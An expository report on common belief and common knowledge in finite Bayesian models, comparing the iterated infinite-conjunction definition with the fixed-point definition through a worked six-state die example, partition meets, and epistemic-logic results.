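# Common Belief: The Infinite Conjunction, the Fixed Point, and Their Evaluation in Finite Bayesian Models

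## States, information and belief: the parts of a finite Bayesian model

An event is common belief in a group when everyone in the group believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Common knowledge is defined the same way, with "knows" in place of "believes". Game theorists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists use both notions when one person's best action depends on what other people will do, and therefore on what those people expect.

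An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows why the higher levels matter. Every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. Then one student mentions it aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but afterwards each student knows that the others know, knows that the others know that, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account of the idea in *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976. Lewis used the term "common knowledge" but later called it unfortunate, because nothing in his account guarantees that what the group holds in common is true.

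Nobody can check the infinite list of conditions one at a time. Another definition replaces the list with a single event that everyone believes whenever it is true. Comparing the two definitions requires an exact account of who believes what in which circumstances. A finite Bayesian model provides this with a finite set of possible circumstances, a probability for each, and a description of which circumstances each person can tell apart.

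### States, cells and posteriors

A state is a full description of how things are, and Ω is the set of all states in the model. An event is a set of states, and it is true at a state when the state belongs to it. For example, the event "it is raining" is the set of all states in which it rains. The event "A and B" is the intersection A ∩ B, "not A" is everything in Ω outside A, and A implies B when A is a subset of B.

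Each person in the model, called a player, has information in the form of a partition, a division of Ω into non-overlapping cells that together cover it. At any state, the player learns only which cell contains that state. The notation Πᵢ(ω) stands for player i's cell at the state ω.

Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, uses an example small enough to work out by hand. It has two players and six states, Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, each with probability 1/6. Player 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. Player 2's cells are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. The states can be pictured as rolls of a fair die. Someone rolls it out of both players' sight, then whispers "1 or 2", "3", "4" or "5 or 6" to player 1, and "1, 3 or 4" or "2, 5 or 6" to player 2. Both players know the rule for the whispers, but neither hears what the other was told. Morris studies the event E = {1, 2, 3},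 that the roll is at most 3. The event F = {1, 2, 3, 4}, that the roll is at most 4, will also be useful.

The prior P is the probability that each state has before anyone learns anything. In Morris's example the players share one prior, and the literature calls this a common prior. Once a player learns their cell, they drop every state outside it and rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that these add up to 1. The result is the player's posterior. For an event A and a cell C with positive probability, the formula is

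P(A | C) = P(A ∩ C) / P(C).

Suppose the die shows 3. Player 2 hears "1, 3 or 4", and the cell {1, 3, 4} has prior probability 3/6. Of its three states, 1 and 3 belong to E, so E ∩ C has prior probability 2/6, and player 2's posterior for E is (2/6)/(3/6) = 2/3. All three states belong to F, so player 2's posterior for F is 1. Player 1 hears "3" and gives probability 1 to both events. Had the die shown 2, player 2 would have heard "2, 5 or 6", and since only one of those three states belongs to E or to F, both posteriors would have been 1/3. The same arithmetic gives every entry for the two players:

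| Player | Cell | Posterior for E = {1, 2, 3} | Posterior for F = {1, 2, 3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | {3} | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | {4} | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | {5, 6} | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | {1, 3, 4} | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | {2, 5, 6} | 1/3 | 1/3 |

There is one row per cell, not per state, because a player who cannot tell two states apart must hold the same posterior at both.

The posteriors also average back to the prior. Player 2 lands in each cell with probability 1/2, so the average of their posteriors for E is ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 1/3 = 1/2, the prior probability of E. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, works in the opposite direction, without assuming that information comes in partitions or that players update by Bayes' rule. He requires that the prior equal the average posterior, that a player give probability 1 to the set of states they consider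 possible, and that they hold the same posterior at every state in that set. From these conditions he proves that each posterior must be the conditional probability given the player's information, and that the information sets must form a partition, apart from possible exceptions of probability zero.

Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology II*, omits the prior and directly assigns each player a probability distribution at each state, because the analysis concerns what players believe at a single moment and not how they came to believe it. The definitions of belief use only posteriors, so this choice does not affect them. A common prior matters when the question is how far the players' posteriors can differ, as in Aumann's theorem that two players with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors for the same event.

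A finite model keeps the ideas of the general case but avoids most of the measure theory. If a player observes a number from a continuous range, each particular observation may have probability zero, and the formula for the posterior then divides zero by zero. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, avoid this by treating two events as the same whenever they differ only by a set of probability zero. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, describe each player's information by the collection of events whose truth the player can determine, which in a finite model are the unions of the player's cells. They also note that their notion of common knowledge is essentially Aumann's when every state has positive probability.

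### Belief as an operation on events

Each state settles which cell each player is in, and so settles every posterior. It follows that "player 2 gives F probability 1" is itself true at some states and false at others, which makes it an event: by the table, it is the set {1, 3, 4}. Belief can therefore be written as an operator, a function that takes an event and returns the event that a player believes it. For player i and any event A:

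- Kᵢ(A), "player i knows A", is the set of states ω at which the whole cell Πᵢ(ω) lies inside A.
- Bᵢ(A), "player i is certain of A", is the set of states ω at which P(A | Πᵢ(ω)) = 1.
- Bᵢᵖ(A), "player i p-believes A", is the set of states ω at which P(A | Πᵢ(ω)) ≥ p, for a number p above 0 and at most 1.

Certainty is p-belief with p = 1. In this report, "belief" without a number always means certainty. This is stricter than everyday usage, because someone who is 99 per cent sure of something does not believe it in this sense.

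The "everyone believes" operator, B∗, is the intersection of the players' individual belief operators. With two players, B∗(A) = B₁(A) ∩ B₂(A), and B∗ᵖ(A) is likewise the set of states at which both players p-believe A. In the example, player 1 is certain of F on {1, 2, 3, 4} and player 2 is certain of it on {1, 3, 4}, so B∗(F) = {1, 3, 4}. Player 1 is certain of E on {1, 2, 3}, but player 2's posterior for E is at most 2/3, so B∗(E) is empty. However, player 2 0.6-believes E on {1, 3, 4}, and both players 0.6-believe it on {1, 3}.

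### What the operators preserve

The operators map sets to sets, so a reader can check their rules one cell at a time. Almost every later argument about common belief reduces to a few of these rules.

All three operators are monotone. If A is a subset of A′, then a player who knows, believes or p-believes A also knows, believes or p-believes A′, because A′ is at least as probable as A within any cell. For example, anyone certain that the roll is at most 3 is also certain that it is at most 4. Similarly, raising p can shrink but never enlarge the set of states at which a player p-believes a given event.

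Knowledge and certainty also distribute over conjunction. A player knows "A and A′" exactly when they know A and know A′, because a cell lies inside both events exactly when it lies inside their intersection. For certainty, if the states outside A and the states outside A′ each have total probability zero in the cell, so does their union. The rule extends to infinitely many events. In a finite model this follows from the finite case, since six states, for example, allow only 64 different events, so an infinite conjunction contains at most 64 distinct ones.

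For p below 1 the rule can fail. In the cell {1, 3, 4}, player 2 gives probability 2/3 to {1, 3} and 2/3 to {3, 4}, but only 1/3 to their intersection, {3}. Morris traces the differences between rival notions of approximate common knowledge to this failure. Two weaker rules still hold, and Kajii and Morris list both for far more general models. If A is a union of player i's own cells, then Bᵢᵖ(A ∩ A′) = A ∩ Bᵢᵖ(A′), because inside A the player is sure of A, so intersecting A′ with A does not change its probability. And if a player p-believes every event in a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … in which each event contains the next, the player also p-believes the intersection of all the events. With finitely many states the sequence eventually stops shrinking, and the intersection is the event at which it stops.

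Players are introspective about their beliefs. A player who p-believes A is certain that they do, and a player who does not p-believe A is certain that they do not. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, prove that the set of states at which player i p-believes an event is always a union of player i's cells, because the posterior does not vary within a cell. The player therefore gives this set probability 1 at every state inside it and 0 at every state outside it. For example, player 2 0.6-believes E on {1, 3, 4}, which is one of player 2's cells. It follows that Bᵢ(Bᵢ(A)) = Bᵢ(A), so a player's beliefs about their own beliefs add nothing. Knowledge is introspective in the same way.

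What a player knows is true, because the actual state lies in the player's cell and the whole cell lies inside the event. Knowledge also implies certainty, because a cell that lies inside an event gives it posterior probability 1. But if some state has prior probability zero, a player can be certain of an event that is false at that state, and so be certain of it without knowing it. Morris observes that certainty is always correct exactly when every state has positive prior probability, and Fukuda shows that knowledge and certainty are then the same operator. Every state in the die example has probability 1/6, so Kᵢ(A) = Bᵢ(A) for every event A.

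The "everyone believes" operator keeps most of these properties because it is an intersection of operators that have them. It is monotone, it distributes over conjunction when p = 1, and in the die example whatever everyone believes is true. But it does not inherit introspection. The set B∗(F) = {1, 3, 4} is one of player 2's cells, but it contains only state 1 of player 1's cell {1, 2}. Player 1 cannot distinguish states 1 and 2, so in either state player 1 cannot know whether B∗(F) holds.

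Suppose again that the die shows 3. Player 1 has heard "3" and player 2 has heard "1, 3 or 4". Both cells lie inside F, so both players know that the roll is at most 4, and by introspection each knows that they know it. Neither has heard the other's whisper, though each knows the rule that produced it. What does each player believe about whether the other believes F, and about what the other believes about their own belief in F?

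## The iterated definition: belief about belief without end

When the die shows 3, each player is certain that the other believes F, the event that the roll is at most 4. Player 1 has heard "3" and can work out that player 2 heard "1, 3 or 4". Player 2 knows only that the roll is 1, 3 or 4, and player 1 believes F at all three. Player 1 is also certain that player 2 believes that player 1 believes F. But player 2 is not certain that player 1 believes that player 2 believes F, because the roll might have been 1. Player 1 would then have heard "1 or 2" and allowed for a 2, a roll at which player 2 does not believe F. The iterated definition of common belief requires such statements of every length to hold, so F is not common belief when the die shows 3.

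### Origins

Several authors arrived at the idea independently within about ten years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first mathematical analysis to a technical report that Friedell wrote in 1967 and published in 1969. His analysis treated propositions as sets. Stephen Schiffer (1972) added a knowledge operator for each person to ordinary sentential logic and defined common knowledge as the whole hierarchy of statements of the form "i knows that j knows that … k knows that A".

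Aumann (1976) started from information partitions and gave two equivalent definitions. According to one, as reported in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge* (Lismont and Mongin 1994), an event is common knowledge at a state when it contains every state reachable from there. One state is reachable from another if a sequence of steps connects them, each between two states in the same cell of some player's partition. In the die example, player 2's cell leads from 3 to 1, player 1's cell from 1 to 2, and player 2's other cell from 2 to 5. The roll of 5 lies outside F, so F is not common knowledge at 3. Player 2's reasoning above failed because of the same three steps.

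Lewis's *Convention* (1969) does not begin with the hierarchy but derives it from a shared piece of evidence. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, restates Lewis's three conditions for a state of affairs W to generate common knowledge of a proposition P:

- Everyone has reason to believe W.
- W indicates to everyone that P.
- W indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe W.

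Here "W indicates to someone that P" means that if this person had reason to believe W, they would thereby have reason to believe P. For example, W might be that a student made an announcement in front of the class, and P that the instructor will be late. Every student has reason to believe that the announcement took place, and it indicates to them that the instructor will be late, so they all have reason to believe that too. The announcement also indicates to each student that the others have reason to believe it took place. If a student can assume that the others draw the same conclusion from it, the student has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe that the instructor will be late. Repeating this step gives each higher level.

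The derivation depends on that assumption about what others will infer. Lewis assumed that people know they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", but Namachivayam finds him unclear about exactly what he needed to assume. The economists Cubitt and Sugden (2003) tried to supply the missing axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. One of these axioms justifies the step from each level to the next. If A indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe B, and Ann has reason to believe that Bob would take B to indicate x, then A indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe x.

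Lewis's levels consist of reasons to believe, which are potential beliefs, so nobody has to hold infinitely many thoughts. Game theorists usually drop W and keep only the list of levels, with actual belief or knowledge at each one. Namachivayam points out that without a shared W, each person may have a different reason for each level and no principled way to combine these into a single reason for all the levels at once. This problem does not arise in a finite Bayesian model, because a player who is certain of each event in an infinite list is certain of their conjunction. But the model does not explain how the players came to share their beliefs, which is what Lewis was trying to explain.

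### The hierarchy as an intersection

Let (B∗)ᵐ(A) be the result of applying the "everyone believes" operator m times to A. The brackets distinguish it from B∗ᵖ(A), the event that everyone p-believes A. Then (B∗)¹(A) = B∗(A), and each further order follows by the rule

(B∗)ᵐ⁺¹(A) = B∗((B∗)ᵐ(A)).

The event that A is common belief is the intersection of all the orders:

C(A) = (B∗)¹(A) ∩ (B∗)²(A) ∩ (B∗)³(A) ∩ …

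Each order implies the one before it. If everyone believes that everyone believes A, then each player believes that they believe A, and so by introspection they believe A. Hence (B∗)²(A) is a subset of B∗(A). Since B∗ is monotone, applying it to both sides gives the same relation between orders 3 and 2, then 4 and 3, and so on. This argument does not require beliefs to be true.

### Individual chains

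Schiffer's version replaces "everyone" with named people. For two players and two levels there are four chains: "1 believes that 1 believes A", "1 believes that 2 believes A", "2 believes that 1 believes A" and "2 believes that 2 believes A". The two versions coincide because certainty distributes over conjunction. At order 2,

(B∗)²(A) = B₁(B₁(A) ∩ B₂(A)) ∩ B₂(B₁(A) ∩ B₂(A))

= B₁B₁(A) ∩ B₁B₂(A) ∩ B₂B₁(A) ∩ B₂B₂(A).

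The general case follows by induction. Suppose that with n players (B∗)ᵐ(A) is the intersection of all chains of length m. Order m + 1 applies each player's operator Bᵢ to that intersection and intersects the results. Certainty distributes over intersections, so Bᵢ attaches to the front of every chain, and (B∗)ᵐ⁺¹(A) is the intersection of all chains of length m + 1. There are n chains of length 1 and each step multiplies the number by n, so there are nᵐ chains of length m. Intersecting over every m shows that A is common belief exactly where every finite chain holds.

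At order 10 there are 1,024 chains for two players and 59,049 for three. Introspection makes most of them redundant. Since BᵢBᵢ(A) = Bᵢ(A), we can drop any immediate repetition of a player's name, so "1 believes that 1 believes that 2 believes A" reduces to "1 believes that 2 believes A". With two players, only the alternating chains remain, two of each length, so mutual belief of order 10 amounts to 20 distinct conditions across lengths 1 to 10. For three players, the corresponding number is 3,069.

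The proof uses distribution at every step. For p-belief with p below 1 that rule can fail, and the two versions then separate.

### Two choices in the wording

Authors differ on whether the list begins with A itself. Tanaka (2024), in *Models for Common Knowledge Logic*, reads "A is common knowledge" as "A is true, everyone knows A, everyone knows that everyone knows A, …", and notes that others begin with "everyone knows A". The choice makes no difference for knowledge, because whatever anyone knows is true. For certainty, it can matter only at a state with prior probability zero. The definition of C(A) above follows the usual convention for common belief and leaves out the truth of A.

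Common belief in this sense need not be true, but the players always commonly believe that it is. In symbols, C(C(A) → A) holds at every state. *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2025) traces this law back to the game theorist Giacomo Bonanno. In a finite Bayesian model, we can prove it one cell at a time. If a player gives A probability 1 in a cell, the player also gives probability 1 to the conditional "if A is common belief, A is true", which is true wherever A is. If the player gives A a lower probability, A is not common belief at any state in the cell, so the conditional is true throughout it. Either way, the player is certain of the conditional. Since this holds for every player at every state, the conditional is common belief everywhere.

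Ågotnes also shows that the laws of common belief depend on the number of players. Call an event open at a state if its negation is not common belief there, which means that some chain of "i thinks it possible that j thinks it possible that …" leads from the state to the event. With two players, if three events are open at a state, then some chain leads from it to a state where two of them are open together. This holds because two of the three chains must begin with the same player. That player considers the first state reached on each of these two chains possible and, by introspection, would still consider both possible at either one, so both events are open there. With three players, each chain can begin with a different player, and the law fails.

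Authors also differ on whether each level repeats the event. Instead of "everyone believes that everyone believes A", one can write "everyone believes that A is true and that everyone believes A". The two are equivalent when belief means certainty. Because certainty distributes over conjunction, B∗(A ∩ B∗(A)) equals B∗(A) ∩ (B∗)²(A), which is (B∗)²(A) since order 2 implies order 1. The same calculation works at every later order. Lismont and Mongin (1995), in *Belief closure*, examine many such rewordings, including the law that common belief of A implies common belief of "A, and everyone believes A". They find that some stop being equivalent once players can believe two things without believing their conjunction.

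### Why no ordinary formula expresses it

Epistemic logic is the formal language in which logicians reason about knowledge and belief. Its formulas are built from letters for basic statements using "not", "and", "or" and operators such as "player 1 believes that". Every formula is finite, so the infinite conjunction that defines common belief is not a formula. Logicians can use a family of simple models to prove the stronger result that no formula is true in exactly the same circumstances as the conjunction.

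Take the states 0, 1, 2, …, N + 1, all equally likely. Player 1's partition pairs 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. Player 2's partition pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. Any state without a partner is a cell of its own. Let q be true at every state except the last. It takes N + 1 steps to get from state 0 to the last state, so at state 0 mutual belief in q holds to order N and fails at order N + 1.

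Whether a formula with at most d nested belief operators is true at state 0 depends only on states at most d steps away. If N is at least d, q is true at all of those states, so the formula has the same truth value at 0 as it would if q were true everywhere. But q would be common belief at 0 if it were true everywhere, and q is not common belief at 0 in the original model, so the formula cannot express common belief. In any one finite model, the sequence of orders stops shrinking at some point, so a finite conjunction is enough there, but no single finite conjunction is enough for all models.

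Logicians therefore usually add "it is common belief that" to the language as a new operator. The resulting logic is not compact. A logic is compact if a set of formulas can be true together whenever every finite part of it can. Consider the infinite set containing "everyone believes q", "everyone believes that everyone believes q", and so on, together with "q is not common belief". Any finite part of this set has a highest order N, and all its formulas are true at state 0 of the model above. The whole set is not true at any state of any model, because q is common belief whenever the formulas of every order are true.

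A proof can use only finitely many premises. All the orders together imply that q is common belief, but no finite number of them does, so common belief cannot be proved from the orders. Completeness results therefore come in two strengths. A strongly complete system has a proof of whatever follows from any set of premises, even an infinite one, while a weakly complete system is guaranteed to have proofs only of formulas that hold without premises. *Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs* (2023) covers sixteen systems and proves strong completeness for the eight without common knowledge but only weak completeness for the eight with it. The same division appears in *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge* (2024), where four of the eight systems include common knowledge.

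Weak completeness is still useful. Lismont and Mongin's 1994 survey describes finite systems that replace the infinite list with a fixed-point axiom and an induction rule. These systems are decidable, so an algorithm can determine in finitely many steps whether a formula is a theorem.

### Logics with infinitely long formulas or proofs

Other logicians allow infinite conjunctions in the formal language. Kaneko and Nagashima introduced an infinitary logic of this kind in the 1990s to study game theory, and Tanaka sets out its rules. The language has a symbol ⋀ that joins countably many formulas (a list numbered 1, 2, 3, …) into one, so the iterated definition can be written as a formula. The conjunction implies each formula in its list, and anything that implies every formula in the list implies the conjunction. By a further axiom, a player who believes each formula in the list also believes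 their conjunction. Heifetz (1999) proved in *Iterative and fixed point common belief* that in a logic of this type, a separate common belief operator with finite axioms is equivalent to the conjunction of all the finite orders of belief.

One can also keep every formula finite and allow a proof step with infinitely many premises, called an ω-rule. In its simplest form, the rule lets one infer "γ implies that q is common knowledge" from the infinite list "γ implies q", "γ implies that everyone knows q", "γ implies that everyone knows that everyone knows q", and so on. *Neighborhood and algebraic models for predicate modal logics with ω-rules* (2025) builds this into its definition of a common knowledge logic, requiring that common knowledge imply every order and that whatever implies every order also imply common knowledge.

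In a language without quantifiers such as "for all x", the system with the ω-rule and the system with finite axioms prove the same theorems. Tanaka also proves that the two remain equivalent when both gain countable conjunctions. When the language gains quantifiers, the ω-rule system stays complete, but a result by the logician Frank Wolter shows that the finite system does not, because no mechanical procedure can list all the valid formulas of the language with quantifiers.

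### Whether the finite orders describe everything

A player's beliefs at every finite order may also fail to settle what the player believes about whether F is common belief. These orders include the player's beliefs about the world, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. "F is common belief" belongs to none of them because it depends on all of them at once.

*The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (Fagin, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 1999) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a countably infinite hierarchy to describe the players' uncertainty completely. Models that represent belief by probabilities satisfy one of the conditions. In models that represent belief by the set of states a player considers possible, whether such a hierarchy describes the uncertainty completely can depend on how rich the descriptions of the states are.

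Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, trace the difference to continuity. Probabilities in these models are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. So if each event in a sequence contains the next, the probability of their intersection is the limit of their probabilities. The orders of mutual belief form such a sequence, so a player's probabilities for the finite orders determine the probability the player gives to F being common belief.

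Knowledge has no such continuity when there are infinitely many states. Suppose one player knows only that some number is finite, and another cannot rule out that it is infinite. Neither knows, for any finite k, that the number is at most k, yet the first player knows that it is finite. If they held probabilities instead, the first player's probability that the number is at most k would tend to 1 as k grows. The second player's would tend to a limit below 1 if that player gave infinity a positive probability.

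Heifetz and Samet model this with two players and a single coin toss. At each order 0, 1, 2, … a player is either "sober" or "drunk", and always knows their own record. A player sober at order 0 knows how the coin landed, and one sober at order m + 1 knows whether the other was sober at order m. Every player is permanently drunk from some finite order on. Neither can tell from knowledge of the finite orders whether the other's final drunken spell began at an even or an odd order, because it might have begun later. Heifetz and Samet then add a stage after all the finite orders, at which a sober player does know this. They continue in the same way through arbitrarily long infinite sequences of stages, and conclude that there is no universal knowledge model, meaning one into which every other knowledge model maps. For probabilistic beliefs, Mertens and Zamir had constructed a universal model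 in 1985.

With finitely many states, the difficulty does not arise for knowledge or for probability. Each new order can only divide the states into smaller groups, and a finite set allows only finitely many divisions. In the die example, F separates {1, 2, 3, 4} from {5, 6}. The players' beliefs about F separate 2 from {1, 3, 4}, because player 2 does not believe F at 2. Their beliefs about each other's beliefs separate 1 from {3, 4}, because at 3 and 4, but not at 1, player 1 is certain that player 2 believes F. No higher order distinguishes 3 from 4, or 5 from 6, so the first two orders of belief about F determine all the higher ones.

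## The fixed-point definition: events that cannot hold without being believed

When a student says in front of the whole class that the instructor will be late, everyone hears the remark and sees the others hearing it. Nobody works through one order of belief after another. The remark cannot be made this way without everyone believing that it has been made, and the fixed-point definition of common belief starts from events of this kind.

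An event G is evident if everyone believes G at every state where G is true, or in symbols, if G ⊆ B∗(G). Lismont and Mongin call such events belief-closed and find earlier versions of the idea in game theory, including the "belief subspaces" of Mertens and Zamir (1985). Monderer and Samet (1989) used evident events to define common belief. Their definition covers belief to any degree p, and Morris restates it in a form that for certainty becomes:

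A is common belief at the state ω if some evident event G contains ω and G ⊆ B∗(A).

In words, something is the case that cannot be the case without everyone believing it, and it also guarantees that everyone believes A.

### One event in place of a list

Let G be the event that the student makes the remark to the whole class, and let A be the event that the instructor will be late. If everyone trusts the student, then G ⊆ B∗(A). Since B∗ is monotone, applying it to both sides gives B∗(G) ⊆ (B∗)²(A). G is evident, so G ⊆ B∗(G), and therefore G ⊆ (B∗)²(A). Repeating this step gives G ⊆ (B∗)ⁿ(A) for every n ≥ 1. Checking the two inclusions G ⊆ B∗(A) and G ⊆ B∗(G) is therefore enough to establish every order of belief in A whenever G occurs. In finite Bayesian models the converse also holds. If every order of belief in A holds at a state, then some evident event that guarantees them all also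 holds there.

A private message has no such effect. In *Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) discusses two cases from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Students must each write down a US state without communicating, and each wins $10 if they all write the same one, provided it is not the state they are in. In one case the professor tells the class that she grew up in Maine. In the other she whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else. The event "she whispers it to every student" is not evident, because when it happens each student believes only that she whispered it to them. Everyone believes she is from Maine, but nobody believes that the others do.

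In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) take from the psychologists Clark and Marshall two ways that a group comes to share a fact openly. Its members may be present together when the fact occurs, as the students are, or they may belong to a community whose members all know it, as licensed drivers know what a red light means.

In the die example, the only evident events are Ω and the empty set, which meets the condition trivially because it is never true. Player 2 can be certain of a true event only if it contains all of {1, 3, 4} or all of {2, 5, 6}. The event {1, 3, 4} is not evident, because when the die shows 1, player 1 hears "1 or 2" and gives the event probability 1/2. The event {2, 5, 6} fails in the same way at 2. Let F be the event that the roll is at most 4. Since Ω contains states where somebody does not believe F, F is not common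 belief at any state.

Some versions of the definition require G to imply A itself, not just that everyone believes A. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives both versions and treats them as equivalent. In Oyama's setting, an event places one condition on each player's own information, and a player believes the event only if that player's condition holds, so whatever everyone believes is true. The two versions differ where beliefs can be false. If G must imply A, then A is true whenever G is, but Monderer and Samet's wording allows a false common belief.

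### Common belief as the largest solution of an equation

Halpern and Moses describe a father who gathers his children and tells them that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. The children do not then learn infinitely many facts one by one. Instead they enter a state of knowledge, S, in which every child knows two things: that someone is muddy, and that S obtains. So S is the same as "everyone knows that someone is muddy and that S obtains". For belief in an arbitrary event A, the corresponding equation is

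X = B∗(A ∩ X).

The unknown X appears on both sides, so the equation does not define X directly. It sets a condition that only some events satisfy, much as only the numbers 0 and 1 satisfy x = x². A solution is called a fixed point because the operation on the right-hand side leaves it unchanged.

To see why the choice of solution matters, let A be Ω, the event that the roll is a number from 1 to 6. The equation becomes X = B∗(X). Ω is a solution, since both players are always certain that the roll is from 1 to 6. The empty set is also a solution, since nobody gives probability 1 to an event with no states. The die example has no other solutions. For instance, {1, 3, 4} fails because B∗({1, 3, 4}) is {3, 4}. If common belief were the smaller solution, the players would never commonly believe that the roll is from 1 to 6, even though at every state everyone believes it, everyone believes that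 everyone believes it, and so on. The empty set solves the equation whatever A is, so the smallest solution is always empty and therefore useless as a definition of common belief.

The greatest solution is the correct one, and it exists because B∗ is monotone. Call G a witness for A if G ⊆ B∗(A ∩ G). Since certainty distributes over conjunction, this condition holds exactly when G is evident and implies that everyone believes A, which is what Monderer and Samet require. Any union of witnesses is a witness, because anyone who believes an event also believes every larger event. The union U of all witnesses for A contains exactly the states at which A is common belief.

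U also solves the equation. U is a witness, so it lies inside B∗(A ∩ U). By monotonicity, B∗(A ∩ U) is also a witness, so it lies inside U. The two sets are therefore equal, and U is the largest solution because every solution is a witness. Halpern and Moses rely on the Knaster–Tarski theorem, by which every monotone function from sets to sets has a greatest fixed point, even when there are infinitely many states.

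### Knowledge and the meet

Aumann (1976) defines common knowledge directly from the players' partitions. A partition is coarser than another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. The meet of the players' partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than all of them. An event is common knowledge at ω if it contains the cell of the meet to which ω belongs.

The meet is the partition that results from merging any players' cells that overlap until no two overlap. In the die example, player 1's cell {1, 2} shares state 1 with player 2's cell {1, 3, 4} and state 2 with player 2's cell {2, 5, 6}, so all three merge into Ω. The meet therefore has a single cell, and only Ω is ever common knowledge. For example, the event that the roll is not 6 is never common knowledge, although both players know it whenever the roll is 1, 3 or 4.

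This changes if player 1 hears "1" or "2" separately where before they heard "1 or 2". The cell {1, 2} splits in two, so nothing connects player 2's cells any longer, and the meet consists of {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. F contains the first of these, so when the die shows 3, it is now common knowledge that the roll is at most 4. Both players still hear the same words at 3. The result changes because player 1 would now hear "1" instead of "1 or 2" if the roll were 1, and player 2 cannot rule out that roll.

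When every state has positive probability, a player is certain of G only if the player's cell lies inside G. An evident event therefore contains both players' cells at each of its states, so it is a union of cells of the meet. The meet's cell at ω is the smallest evident event that contains ω. Morris proves that common knowledge and common belief coincide under this assumption, and that Aumann's condition implies common belief even when some states have probability zero.

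Reachability links the meet to chains of knowledge. The meet's cell at ω contains exactly the states reachable from ω, because merging overlapping cells collects every state connected to ω by a path through the players' cells.

Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2013), in *Proof of Proposition 2.17*, read a path backwards to show how knowledge fails. Suppose the die shows 4, with the original whispers, and take the event that the roll is not 6. Player 2 cannot tell 4 from 1, player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, and player 2 cannot tell 2 from 6. So at 2, player 2 does not know that the roll is not 6. At 1, player 1 does not know that player 2 knows it, and at 4, player 2 does not know that player 1 knows that player 2 knows it. Each step of the path adds one "knows that" to the chain. Conversely, if every reachable state lies inside an event, no chain about that event can fail, because a failure would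 give a path to a state outside it.

Lismont and Mongin say that Aumann's meet version is roughly a fixed-point definition and the reachability version roughly an iterated one. They find the two so immediately equivalent that working with partitions alone reveals no interesting difference. Milgrom (1981) restated Aumann's definition as axioms on an operator that maps events to events. According to Lismont and Mongin's 1994 survey, this clarified how public and common knowledge are connected and, together with a later paper by Bacharach, introduced economists to belief operators.

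### The axiom and the rule of induction

Milgrom's axioms correspond informally to two principles with which logicians describe common belief in finite formulas. In the version of Lismont and Mongin, they are:

- The fixed-point axiom: C(A) → B∗(C(A) ∧ A). If A is common belief, everyone believes that A is true and that it is common belief.
- The rule of induction: from A → B∗(A), infer B∗(A) → C(A). If A is the kind of statement that everyone believes whenever it is true, then A is common belief whenever everyone believes it.

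The axiom alone is too weak, because an operator C that was never true of anything would satisfy it, just as the empty set satisfies the equation. The rule excludes such an operator by requiring an evident event to be common belief whenever everyone believes it. Halpern and Moses state the axiom for knowledge as an equivalence, C(A) ↔ B∗(A ∧ C(A)), reading B∗ as "everyone knows". Lismont and Mongin derive the missing half, B∗(A ∧ C(A)) → C(A). By the axiom, everyone believes "A and A is common belief" whenever it is true. So, by the rule, this statement is common belief if everyone believes it, and then A, which it implies, is also common belief.

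The rule's premise has to hold at every state of the model. At a roll of 3, F is true and both players believe it, so the conditional "if F, then everyone believes F" is true. At a roll of 2, F is true but player 2 does not believe it, so the conditional is false. If the rule required the conditional to hold only at 3, it would wrongly imply that F is common belief.

Halpern and Moses give the rule a slightly different form: if A implies that everyone knows both A and A′, then A implies that A′ is common knowledge. The rule applies to the muddy children when A is the father's announcement and A′ is "someone is muddy". Halpern and Moses call it induction because its proof goes through the orders of knowledge one at a time, as induction in arithmetic goes through the numbers.

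C(A) is evident by the axiom, so the rule implies that whenever A is common belief, it is common belief that A is common belief. Lismont and Mongin show that this holds even if individual players are not introspective. But the lack of common belief need not be common belief, even if every player is certain of what they do not believe. For example, player 1 may doubt A while player 2 is wrongly certain that A is common belief. This cannot happen with knowledge in the die example, because nobody can know something false.

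### Which definition gives the concept

Jon Barwise argued in *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988) that the fixed point is the best analysis of the ordinary, pre-theoretical idea of common knowledge. He compared it with the iterated definition and with an account based on a shared environment, and found that no two of the three are equivalent. The iterated definition and the fixed point are equivalent only under assumptions that Barwise considered false of knowledge but less implausible of merely having information, at least in finite situations.

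Lismont (1995), in *Common Knowledge*, sets out the model behind Barwise's argument. A situation is a set of facts, such as that a player holds a certain card or that a player knows a certain situation. Players share a situation s when they are in a second situation in which each of them knows both s and the second situation itself. Written as a set, the second situation is indirectly a member of itself. Standard set theory forbids this, so Barwise used a theory that replaces the prohibition with an axiom allowing such sets, and in that theory the shared situation exists and is unique. The self-reference is therefore a feature of the shared situation, not a defect in its definition. It matches how two people experience a card lying face up on the table, since each sees the card and also the scene in which both are looking at it.

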